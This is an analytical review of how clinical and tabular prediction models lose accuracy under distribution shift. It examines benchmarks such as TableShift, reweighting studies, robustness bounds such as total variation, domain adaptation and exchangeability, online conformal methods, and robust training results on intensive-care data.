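*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and compared 19 methods on them. For each task, the researchers trained models on some groups of people, then tested them on new people from those groups and on a group left out of training. The loss of accuracy in the left-out group correlated at 0.71 with the squared change in the outcome rate. Accuracy in the training groups and the change in outcome rate together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the left-out group. The benchmark's measures of change in P(X) and P(Y|X) had no clear relation to the loss.

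Seven of the tasks concern health. Four use hospital records and three use health surveys. The table gives the results for CatBoost, the decision-tree method that overall came closest to the best accuracy in the new groups. Each cell shows the result for the familiar groups first and the new group second.

| Outcome | What sets the new group apart | Outcome rate | Accuracy of CatBoost | Accuracy of always predicting "no" |
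|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis within 6 hours | length of stay | 1.2% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
| Death in intensive care patients | insurance | 8.5% → 12.4% | 93.4% → 89.2% | 91.5% → 87.6% |
| Long stay in intensive care | insurance | 39.8% → 45.6% | 71.0% → 67.4% | 60.2% → 54.4% |
| Readmission with diabetes | admission source | 41.6% → 49.4% | 65.9% → 61.8% | 58.4% → 50.6% |
| Diabetes | race | 12.7% → 17.4% | 87.7% → 83.3% | 87.3% → 82.6% |
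| Raised blood lead in children | poverty | 2.9% → 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
| Hypertension | body mass index | 40.2% → 58.4% | 67.0% → 59.9% | 59.8% → 41.6% |

For sepsis and blood lead, CatBoost and most of the other methods were exactly as accurate as a rule that always predicts "no". Such a rule's error rate equals the outcome rate, so its accuracy falls by 6.3 percentage points when sepsis rises from 1.2% to 7.5% of records, whether the cause is a different mix of patients, a looser definition or a change in treatment. Part of the correlation between accuracy and outcome rate therefore follows from how accuracy is calculated. Using AUROC would have avoided this, but the main results use accuracy.

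The seven health tasks are also too few to give a reliable correlation. The correlation is about 0.7 with CatBoost's losses but −0.3 with those of the tree-based models that Gardner and colleagues used as their baseline, and the hypertension task accounts for most of this difference. Most clinical validations study changes between hospitals or over time, but none of the seven tasks includes either.

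The lack of a relation with concept shift is also uninformative, because the benchmark measures concept shift without using outcomes. Gardner and colleagues fed the features of both groups into a trained neural network and compared its internal activations. This comparison can detect a change in P(X) but not a change in P(Y|X). Across the 15 tasks, the measure correlated at 0.99 with the measure of covariate shift. Gardner and colleagues describe all three measures as approximations that cannot show what caused a loss.

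### The testbed of Liu and colleagues

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, did use outcomes from both sides. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on another, and divided the loss of accuracy with DISDE, which compares P(Y|X) only on kinds of people found in both datasets. They concentrated on 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which P(Y|X) was the main cause.)

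The share of the performance loss caused by changes in P(Y|X) varied with the task. These changes accounted for all of the 16.1-point loss when a model of taxi journey times moved from New York to Bogotá, and for 60% of the 21.6-point loss when a model of road-accident severity moved from California to Oregon. For public health insurance in New York between 2010 and 2017, they accounted for only 13% of a 6.4-point loss. Liu and colleagues found that changes in P(X) were prominent only in shifts over time like this one. That pattern may not hold for ageing hospital models, since EuroSCORE's predictions went wrong over a similar period mainly because P(Y|X) had changed.

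Three of the five datasets come from a US census survey and two from traffic records. None is clinical, and Liu and colleagues note that medical data may show other types of shift. They suspect that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data because important causes are missing. In one test that supports this, a model that predicted income lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 points after they added a feature for how well each person spoke English. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

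Hospital records also omit many causes of illness, so changes in P(Y|X) are plausibly common there too. But as in the earlier frailty example, the share attributed to P(Y|X) depends on which variables the data include.

Later work on the same kind of data also found changes in P(Y|X) to be the most common shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 revision of the study by Liu and colleagues, found this across five datasets, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* found it across 7,650 pairs. All of those pairs come from the census survey that supplied three of the original five datasets, so they add little evidence about other fields.

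### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

The two benchmarks could classify the same failure differently. In the earlier example, a finding occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If the disease rises from 5% to 20% of patients while P(X|Y) stays the same, the change is a pure prevalence shift. A model built at the lower rate gives a risk of 30% to patients with the finding and about 1% to everyone else, so with a threshold of 50% it predicts "no disease" for all of them. Its error rises from 5% to 20%, matching the change in the outcome rate, as in several TableShift tasks. DISDE would attribute 5.1 of the 15 percentage points to the mix of patients and 9.9 to P(Y|X), so Liu and colleagues would count the failure as mainly a change in P(Y|X).

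The two measures overlap because P(Y) can change under all four types of shift, and P(Y|X) normally changes under all of them except covariate shift. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use "label shift" loosely, for any change in P(Y). A strong link between accuracy and P(Y) therefore doesn't show that prevalence shift is common. A large share attributed to changes in P(Y|X) is evidence against pure covariate shift, but it doesn't distinguish between prevalence, outcome-definition and concept shift, which need different repairs.

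The choice of data probably matters too. Liu and colleagues mostly compared places, where wages, laws and language differ, while most TableShift tasks compare groups of people within one dataset. Both benchmarks also selected cases where performance dropped, but by different rules. For TableShift, Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant loss and, where no split was obvious, chose the one with the largest loss. Liu and colleagues' 8-point threshold would have excluded all seven health tasks in the table, since CatBoost lost at most 7.1 points on them. Neither benchmark can therefore show what share of ordinary deployments fail, or why.

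### Reweighting on three health datasets

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) provide a more clinical test in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*. Their method, SGShift, looks for a small set of features that can explain a change in P(Y|X). They also tried reweighting on three health datasets, with several kinds of model on each, to check whether a simpler type of shift could explain the same losses.

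| Prediction | Original patients | New patients | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission with diabetes | 49,213 not admitted through the emergency room | 24,402 admitted through the emergency room | 33 |
| Hospital admission with Covid-19 | 11,268 diagnosed before 2022 | 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022, early in the Omicron wave | 30 |
| Hospital costs of critically ill patients | 5,453 who survived their stay | 1,817 who died in hospital | 64 |

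Reweighting by features recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and often changed little or made the model worse. Reweighting by outcome recovered less than 25% on average and explained the loss in only one case. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither covariate shift nor prevalence shift alone can explain these losses, though they suspect the samples were too small for reweighting by features to work.

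Small samples are a reasonable explanation for the cost data, which have 64 features and only 1,817 new patients, but a poor one for the readmission data, which have more than 73,000 patients and half as many features. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 10,000 records were enough for fairly accurate weights. Poor overlap could still have made the effective sample size small in the readmission data.

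The 15% also doesn't measure how much of the loss came from covariate shift, because reweighting during training can only correct a model that fits the new patients worse than it could. In the two-age example, the larger share of older patients raised the error by 4.5 points, which was half of the total loss. Retraining with weights would recover 0% of the loss, because age is the only feature and the model already predicts as well as it can for each age group.

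SGShift recovered 90% of the loss by adjusting the effect of fewer than a third of the features, and sometimes of only one. But unlike reweighting by features, it uses the new patients' outcomes to fit the adjustment. Such an adjustment can also repair a model that was inaccurate for patients who were rare in the original data, so its success does not prove that P(Y|X) changed.

Finally, Lyu and colleagues chose the three splits because they expected them to show concept shift. The split by death in hospital could not occur in deployment, since nobody knows on admission which patients will die. The study is good evidence that reweighting can fail badly on real clinical data, but it cannot show how often this happens.

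### Prognostic and diagnostic models

Published validations show more directly how clinical models perform in new places. Van Amsterdam used a systematic review of 2,030 external validations of 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models. Among the validations with enough data, the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones.

Van Amsterdam's rule predicts this difference, since prognostic models mostly use causes of the outcome and diagnostic models mostly use its effects. For example, a prognostic model that predicts cardiovascular events from age and diabetes might be moved from general practice to a diabetes clinic. Every patient there has diabetes, so that feature no longer helps to rank them, and the AUROC is likely to fall even if every predicted risk is correct. If a diagnostic model that detects stroke on brain scans is moved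 to a specialist stroke centre, more of its patients will have stroke. The AUROC does not change as long as scans look the same as before both for patients with stroke and for patients without it.

The size of the difference is uncertain. The 16 diagnostic validations cover only 11 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of variances runs from 3.4 to 15.1. This interval may be too narrow, because validations of the same model are not independent. Diagnostic models may also have been validated at hospitals more similar to those where they were developed, or in larger validations. Either would reduce the variation for reasons unrelated to causes and effects.

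Even a precise ratio would not give the share of failures due to each type, because a different treatment or outcome definition can also change the AUROC. Van Amsterdam notes that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with disease prevalence, which would not happen if prevalence shift always occurred in its pure form.

### Counting clinical failures by type

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a clinical count. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues searched for clinical studies that had tried to correct a model for changes over time, and found 15 among 4,457 publications. They recorded which changes each study associated with the shift, and a study could report more than one.

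| Reported change | Studies (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 8 |
| Mix of patients | 3 |
| Relation between features and outcome | 2 |
| Record-keeping system | 2 |
| None reported | 5 |

A changed outcome rate is the most common entry in the table, but it is also the easiest change to notice, and any of the four types of shift can produce it. The studies did not formally define shift, so the table mainly shows what researchers chose to mention.

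The changes in performance are somewhat more informative. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that examined it, but AUROC or a similar measure declined in only 3 of the 12 that examined one. All three used data from the same Boston hospital, and two of them linked the decline to a new record-keeping system. Worse calibration with a stable AUROC fits prevalence shift, but it also fits a general improvement in treatment, as with EuroSCORE in the analysis of cardiac surgery by Hickey and colleagues, which is one of the 15 studies. The pattern therefore makes it less likely that a change in patient mix alone is the usual cause, but it does not distinguish prevalence shift from concept shift.

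In 2024, Lasko and colleagues found no experiment that compared developers' errors with real differences between sites as causes of failure. Such an experiment would not show how often each type of shift is responsible. They group a changed outcome definition with overfitting and information leaks, as problems developers can control, and treat differences in prevalence and hospital routine as inherent in clinical data. They expect the inherent differences to cause many of the failures, but they support this with arguments rather than a count.

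Most published validations report too little to show which type of shift caused a failure. A fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72 could mean that the new patients are more similar to one another, that the hospital defines the outcome differently, or that a feature has lost its meaning. Calibration would narrow down the cause, but researchers often report only the AUROC. The review *Prognostic Modelling Studies of Coronary Heart Disease* found this for most of the externally validated models it covered.

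Even when a paper reports both measures, readers can rarely compare P(Y|X) between the two settings, because that requires patient-level records from each. Debray and colleagues could distinguish their three validations of the thrombosis model because they had records from all four samples. A team validating someone else's model usually has only its own patients' records and either a published formula or, if the model is proprietary, just its scores.

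Some study designs recover part of the missing information. In an abstract for the 2020 symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues describe testing models for acute coronary syndromes on individual patient data from five clinical trials, with and without several forms of recalibration. If correcting only the average risk restores calibration, a roughly uniform change in risk is a likely cause. If it does not, the effects of particular features may have changed, or the original model may have been overfitted. To tell a changed definition from a changed disease, researchers would also need the developers' rule for recording the outcome and records of the new patients detailed enough to apply it.

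## Robustness guarantees for shifts not known in advance

Reweighting adjusts for a new mix of patients, and prevalence correction adjusts for a new frequency of the outcome, but developers seldom know which kind of shift to expect at the next hospital. They can instead certify a model's performance for every population that differs from the development data by no more than a set amount. This requires them to assume a limit on the size of the shift, but they don't have to know its type.

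### Limits for every nearby population

Guarantees against shifts not known in advance come from distributionally robust optimization, a method for finding decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In many later versions, the set contains every distribution within a fixed distance (the radius) of the historical data.

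The simplest distance for this purpose is total variation, TV(P, Q), which is the share of patients one would have to replace to turn one population into the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that P and Q give to each combination of patient features and outcome.

Let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on a patient of kind z, with values between 0 and 1, and let R_P and R_Q be its average loss in the two populations. Then

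R_Q − R_P = Σ [q(z) − p(z)] ℓ(z)

Kinds of patient that are rarer under Q contribute zero or less, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. For the remaining kinds, ℓ(z) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the sum either. The result is the total excess of Q over P, which is exactly TV(P, Q). Therefore

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q)

In the two-age example, the error rose from 8% to 17%, so a correct limit needs a radius of at least 0.09. A developer who had chosen 0.05 would have wrongly certified an error of at most 13%. The developer also has to choose the radius before seeing the new hospital, and a radius that contains this hospital must be much larger than 0.09.

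| Kind of patient | Development data | New hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, model right | 76% | 46% | −30 points |
| Younger, model wrong | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Older, model right | 16% | 37% | +21 points |
| Older, model wrong | 4% | 13% | +9 points |

The increases add up to 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.30 and the limit on the error is 38%, more than twice the true error. Most of the distance comes from older patients whom the model classifies correctly and who therefore don't add to its errors.

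No tighter bound is possible without a further assumption. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the worst distribution for small radii, which moves probability from the case with the lowest loss to the case with the highest. Here, that would be a hospital where 9% of the patients, all of whom the model would have classified correctly, are replaced by patients it misclassifies. The hospital's distance from the development data is 0.09, and the model's error there is exactly 17%.

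The earlier limit for a new outcome definition is a special case of this one, because relabelling a share of the patients moves the population by at most that share. Both are weak when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a radius of 0.02 includes a hospital where the model misses every case.

Other distances give somewhat tighter limits. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The limit depends on the mean and variance of the loss in the development data. It needs no access to the model's internals, whereas earlier certificates of this kind required smooth models and worked only for small ones. The two hospitals in the example are 0.23 apart in Hellinger distance, which gives a limit of 33% instead of 38%.

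One can also define the set of distributions as mixtures of patient groups instead of by a distance. The model errs on 20% of older and 5% of younger development patients, so its error in any mixture of the two is at most 20% if the error within each group stays the same. This limit is looser than the 12.5% from reweighting, but the developer does not need to know the new age mix. The true error of 17% is below the limit only by luck, because the error among older patients had risen to 26%.

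### Choosing the radius

Kuhn and colleagues describe sets whose radius shrinks to zero as historical data accumulate. According to *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the usual formula for a radius fixed in advance depends on factors such as the sample size and the tails of the distribution. Such a radius allows for sampling error in the development data. With a million patients, the radius would be close to zero, but the new hospital would still be 0.30 away from the development data.

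The radius is easier to choose if the type of shift is known. Under pure prevalence shift, for instance, the total variation distance equals the change in prevalence. If a disease rises from 5% to 20% of patients, the error can therefore rise by at most 15 percentage points, which is how much it rose for the earlier model that predicted "no disease" for everyone. Weber and colleagues likewise link their radius to the size of a change in outcome frequencies or in features. But a developer who knows the type of shift could also use the corrections designed for it.

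### The domain-adaptation bound

A hospital that has its patients' features but not their outcomes might try to measure the distance between the training data and its own instead of assuming it. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, so they replace it with a distance that counts only differences relevant to the models under consideration.

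Let H be the class of yes-or-no rules that the developers consider, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Any two rules in H disagree about some share of patients, and that share may differ between hospitals. Let D be the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. If H is not too complex, unlabelled records from both hospitals are enough to estimate D. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for every rule in H,

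error at new hospital ≤ development error + D + λ

where λ is the smallest total, over all rules in H, of a rule's development error and its error at the new hospital. (They also add a margin for estimating D from samples.)

The proof compares the model with the rule h* that achieves this smallest total.

1. Where the model and h* disagree about a development patient, one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree on a share of patients no larger than the sum of their two development errors.
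2. At the new hospital, the share on which they disagree is larger by at most D.
3. The model can be wrong at the new hospital only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Adding these shares gives the bound.

Suppose the model in the two-age example predicts "no" for everyone, so it is wrong only for patients who have the outcome, and suppose H contains every rule based on age group. Then D is 30%, which comes from two rules that disagree only about older patients. The best rule for both hospitals together also predicts "no" for everyone, so λ is 8% + 17% = 25%. The limit is 8% + 30% + 25% = 63%, far above the true error of 17%.

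A worse problem is that 17 of the 25 points in λ are the error at the new hospital, which the bound is meant to limit. No one can calculate λ without outcomes from that hospital, and a hospital with enough outcomes to estimate λ could estimate its model's error directly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is relative to the best joint rule, and regard a small λ as the relevant case for adaptation. A small λ is plausible for their example of spam filters, since users mostly agree on what spam is, but less plausible for sepsis.

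The bound also explains a risk in a popular family of methods, which train a neural network to produce similar internal features for patients from both hospitals. This reduces D, but it can raise λ if the network discards information that the outcome depends on. In the satellite-image test by Cai and colleagues, a network trained this way lost as much accuracy as an ordinary one.

### Why development data are not enough

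No cleverer formula can remove the need for an assumption. Suppose someone computes a limit on a finished model's error from the development data and the features of the new hospital's patients. Now imagine two possible hospitals, A and B, whose patients have the same features but follow opposite outcome rules. Whenever patients with certain features have the outcome at A, patients with those features do not have it at B. Every yes-or-no prediction is then right at one hospital and wrong at the other, so

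error at A + error at B = 1

At least one of the two errors is one half or more. The data behind the limit are the same in both cases, so the limit cannot depend on which hospital is the real one. To hold with 95% probability at either hospital, it must therefore be at least one half with 95% probability. Predictions made by tossing a coin would have an error of one half at both hospitals.

The result is worse for a good model. If it errs on 8% of patients at A, it errs on 92% at B, so no valid upper limit on its error rate can be below 92%. Neither more development patients nor more unlabelled records from the new hospital would lower this limit.

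A partial reversal of outcomes is realistic, although no real hospital reverses every outcome. Suppose that two definitions of sepsis disagree on 4% of patients, and that the model is wrong about another 10% under both. The model is wrong about each disputed patient under exactly one definition, so its two error rates add up to 24%. At least one of them must therefore be 12% or higher, and no upper limit on the error rate below 12% can be valid under both definitions.

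*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without outcomes from the new population, pure covariate shift is not enough to guarantee successful learning. The features must also be similar in the two populations, and some rule in the class considered must be accurate in both. The paper also constructs pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart using the available data, in which reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

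These proofs show that no useful limit can hold at every conceivable hospital. Guarantees may still be possible if they rely on assumptions about which hospitals occur, or if they are made after the new hospital's outcomes are known.

### Treating hospitals as random draws

Suppose developers test a finished model at 19 hospitals that played no part in training it, then sell it to a twentieth. If the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the twenty is equally probable, each is equally likely to have the highest error. The chance that the model's error at the new hospital exceeds its highest error at the other 19 is therefore at most 1/20, or in general 1/(n + 1) after testing at n hospitals.

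The guarantee holds for any type of shift, even if the new hospital has older patients, rarer disease, a different definition of the outcome and different treatments all at once. It is consistent with the impossibility proof because it is an average over hospitals. If hospitals with opposite outcomes are common, some will probably be among the 19 and raise the limit. If they are rare, the new hospital is unlikely to be one, but if it is, the guarantee does not limit how large its error can be.

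The argument requires testing the model at many hospitals. In the study of Epic's sepsis model in four health systems, the lowest AUROC of version 1 was 0.65. If health systems were exchangeable, the chance of a fifth system falling below that figure could be as high as 1/5. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing 99 systems. Developers also cannot count hospitals whose data they used for training, because the model's errors there will be lower than at new hospitals.

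Exchangeability is doubtful when the test sites are large academic centres and the new site is a rural clinic. A developer could reduce this problem by choosing the test sites at random from those that might use the model.

No similar guarantee holds over time, because a sample can't include future years. EuroSCORE overestimated deaths far more in 2011 than in 2001. If a model's error grows steadily, each new year will be the worst so far, whereas if the years were exchangeable, the chance of that would shrink as more years accumulated.

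Some changes also affect every hospital at once. Butler and colleagues note that Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A test at 19 hospitals in 2019 would have sampled 19 hospitals but only one year. Applying the rank argument to the next year would require data from 19 earlier years without a trend.

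### Inferring the hidden shift from the visible one

Another reply is that the worst cases in the proof may not occur in practice. Hospitals A and B have identical features but completely different outcomes. Real populations that are similar in their recorded features may also be similar in everything else.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 replication studies in social science, carried out at 65 sites. It measured how far the recorded features of participants shifted between sites, and how far the remaining distribution shifted among participants with the same features. The second shift, which corresponds to a change in P(Y|X), was substantial, but on a standardised scale it was usually no larger than the first. If hospitals followed the same pattern, one could use the measured shift in features to set a radius for the change in P(Y|X).

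The pattern is probably weaker in medicine. Replication sites try to follow the same protocol and measure the outcome in the same way, which removes two of the main causes of failure in clinical models. The studies also estimated average effects rather than testing prediction models. Jin and colleagues treat changed recruitment as a counter-example, and hospitals often change whom they admit or refer.

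The thrombosis model validated by Debray and colleagues is a small clinical counter-example to the finding of Jin and colleagues. Its predicted risks were clearly too high in the validation sample most similar to the development data, but almost exactly right on average in a sample that differed more. Two samples are weak evidence, and the two groups measured similarity differently. Still, Jin and colleagues' finding seems to apply better to studies that share a protocol, such as the sites of a clinical trial, than to a sepsis model bought by an unfamiliar hospital.

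### Guarantees that use new outcomes

Online conformal methods need no assumption about the shift because they keep learning from outcomes after deployment. Take the earlier model that predicts length of stay with a range around each prediction, and scale its errors so that the largest possible error is 1. The range contains every stay within a threshold q of the prediction. After each discharge, the hospital updates the threshold:

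new q = old q + γ × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last range failed to contain the true stay and 0 if it did contain it, α is the target miss rate and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a miss and falls by 0.005 after a success. Adding up the updates over T patients gives

average miss rate = α + (last q − first q) / (γT)

The threshold q cannot drift far below 0 or above 1. When q is above 1, the predicted range contains every possible stay and never misses, so q falls. When q is below 0, the range is empty and always misses, so q rises. After 1,000 patients, the average miss rate is therefore at most about 12.1%, whatever order the patients arrive in and however their risks change.

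The guarantee holds only on average over time. If a sudden shift raises the threshold that patients need from 0.3 to 0.9, the method misses 14 patients in a row before it catches up, and it may later compensate with ranges too wide to be useful. It also needs each outcome before it can adjust, which is workable for length of stay but not for cancer recurrence within five years.

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler routine called recurring local validation. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording predictions and comparing them with what happens to patients, and adjusts the model if necessary. After the model goes live, the hospital repeats the tests at regular intervals. The routine comes from software companies, which monitor and update their models in the same way.

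They also argue against a hospital without data relying on a successful validation in a similar population, because there is no validated measure of similarity between populations, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have very different equipment and ways of working. Both points also apply to inferring a change in P(Y|X) from a shift in features.

Testing a model on local patients gives an ordinary held-out certificate that accounts for every type of shift that has already happened. With 1,000 local patients and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so an observed error of 17% gives an upper limit of 20.9%. If a hospital wants all of its monthly certificates for a year to be valid simultaneously, it has to divide δ by 12, which widens the margin to 5.2 points. Each certificate describes the patients already tested, and applying it to next month's patients still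 assumes that nothing has changed.

### Robust training on intensive-care records

Developers can also try to make the model itself less sensitive to shift. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They divided adult intensive-care patients into four periods between 2008 and 2019, each with roughly 9,000 to 10,000 patients, and counted each patient once. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

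Networks trained on data from 2008–2010 lost little performance on some of these tasks and much more on others. The largest loss was for sepsis, where the AUROC was 0.090 lower in 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). The researchers did not look for the cause. A change in the written definition of sepsis is an unlikely cause, since they applied Sepsis-3 to all the years. The share of patients with sepsis fell only from 12.7% to 10.6%, and a pure prevalence shift would have left the AUROC unchanged. Average age hardly changed, though other features may have changed considerably.

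Guo and colleagues trained networks on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on data from 2017–2019. They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with three other approaches.

- GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever training period has the largest error. It is a form of distributionally robust optimization that protects against any mixture of the training periods.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for internal features from which the same final prediction rule works best in every period.
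- Distribution matching makes the internal features or predictions similar across periods. The study used three versions, one of them adversarial learning, in which a second network tries to identify the period and the first learns to prevent it. These versions could also use up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

None of the methods gave a clear gain over ordinary training on the same years. Some networks did significantly better and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. In the abstract, they report AUROC differences from −0.003 to 0.050 but don't explain which sign favours the new methods. Tuning mostly led to settings at which the methods barely affected training, and stronger settings did not help.

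The sepsis results were expressed in terms of 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alarm raised when the predicted risk reaches 10%.

| Training | Tested on | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 | 22% |
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Ordinary, 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 | 22% |
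| Adversarial, 2008–2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled patients | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 | 22% |
| Ordinary, 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 | 23% |

The hospital would have expected the results in the first row but got those in the second. Six more years of labelled data brought the PPV back to 22%, while adversarial learning prevented one further false alarm. Across the four tasks, the additional years raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, but it was still up to 0.071 lower than for networks trained on 2017–2019 data.

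The theory above helps explain this. GroupDRO protects against mixtures of past periods, and 2017–2019 may not have been such a mixture. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distribution matching fails when the outcome rate or the relation between features and outcome changes, and λ can be large in those cases. But the study covers one hospital and one kind of neural network, so it is fairly weak evidence against robust training in general.

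### Later results on clinical data

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, report much larger gains for a new method, ExtraCare, which separates the model's internal features for each patient into a part that predicts the outcome and a part that identifies the data source. They tested how well it transferred from the US Northeast and South to the West and Midwest in eICU intensive-care patients, and from earlier patients to those seen after 2021 in OCHIN, a collection of US clinic records. The table gives the AUROC for predicting heart failure.

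| Training | eICU, new regions | OCHIN, later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| Adversarial learning | 0.854 | 0.928 |
| ExtraCare | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| Outcomes from the new data | 0.925 | 0.972 |

ExtraCare recovered 92% of the gap between the table's first and last rows on eICU and 70% on OCHIN. Adversarial learning, the only method in the table that Guo and colleagues had also tested, recovered 11% and 24%. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about adversarial learning but disagree about whether a better method exists. Hu and colleagues did not test GroupDRO or IRM.

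ExtraCare needs unlabelled patient records from the new population, and its derivation assumes covariate shift. The results come from its developers, and nobody can tell from a new hospital's unlabelled records whether it will work as well there. The developers also tested moving models from primary care to specialised OCHIN clinics. Every method performed worse after the move, most of all in mental health clinics and school-based health centres, but ExtraCare's performance fell least.

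*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used no individual records from the new hospitals. Its models predicted whether colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver would return within five years of surgery, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. A model built on Johns Hopkins patients who had surgery alone was off by less than 10 percentage points on average in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but by nearly 35 in Graz. Five years after surgery, 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were free of recurrence, compared with about 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz.

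Calibration was generally worse where the joint distribution of features and outcomes was further from the training data, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. This supports the idea of a radius around the training data, but a hospital needs outcome data to measure the distance. Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions, because a difference in average recurrence that the features do not explain both adds to the distance and counts as a calibration error.

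To make the models more robust, Bertsimas and colleagues weighted the training patients to resemble those in a published meta-analysis. Average calibration at the other hospitals improved for 3 of the 5 training groups with surgery alone and 4 of the 5 with chemotherapy, by about 5% to more than 50%. The ranking of patients hardly changed. The weights leave P(Y|X) unchanged, because each depends only on a patient's predicted risk, which is computed from the features. The researchers nevertheless call their main weights "concept weights" and present them as a correction for a changed P(Y|X). The gain in calibration more likely comes from fitting the models better at the risk levels common elsewhere. It is also uncertain, because several training groups had fewer than 200 patients.
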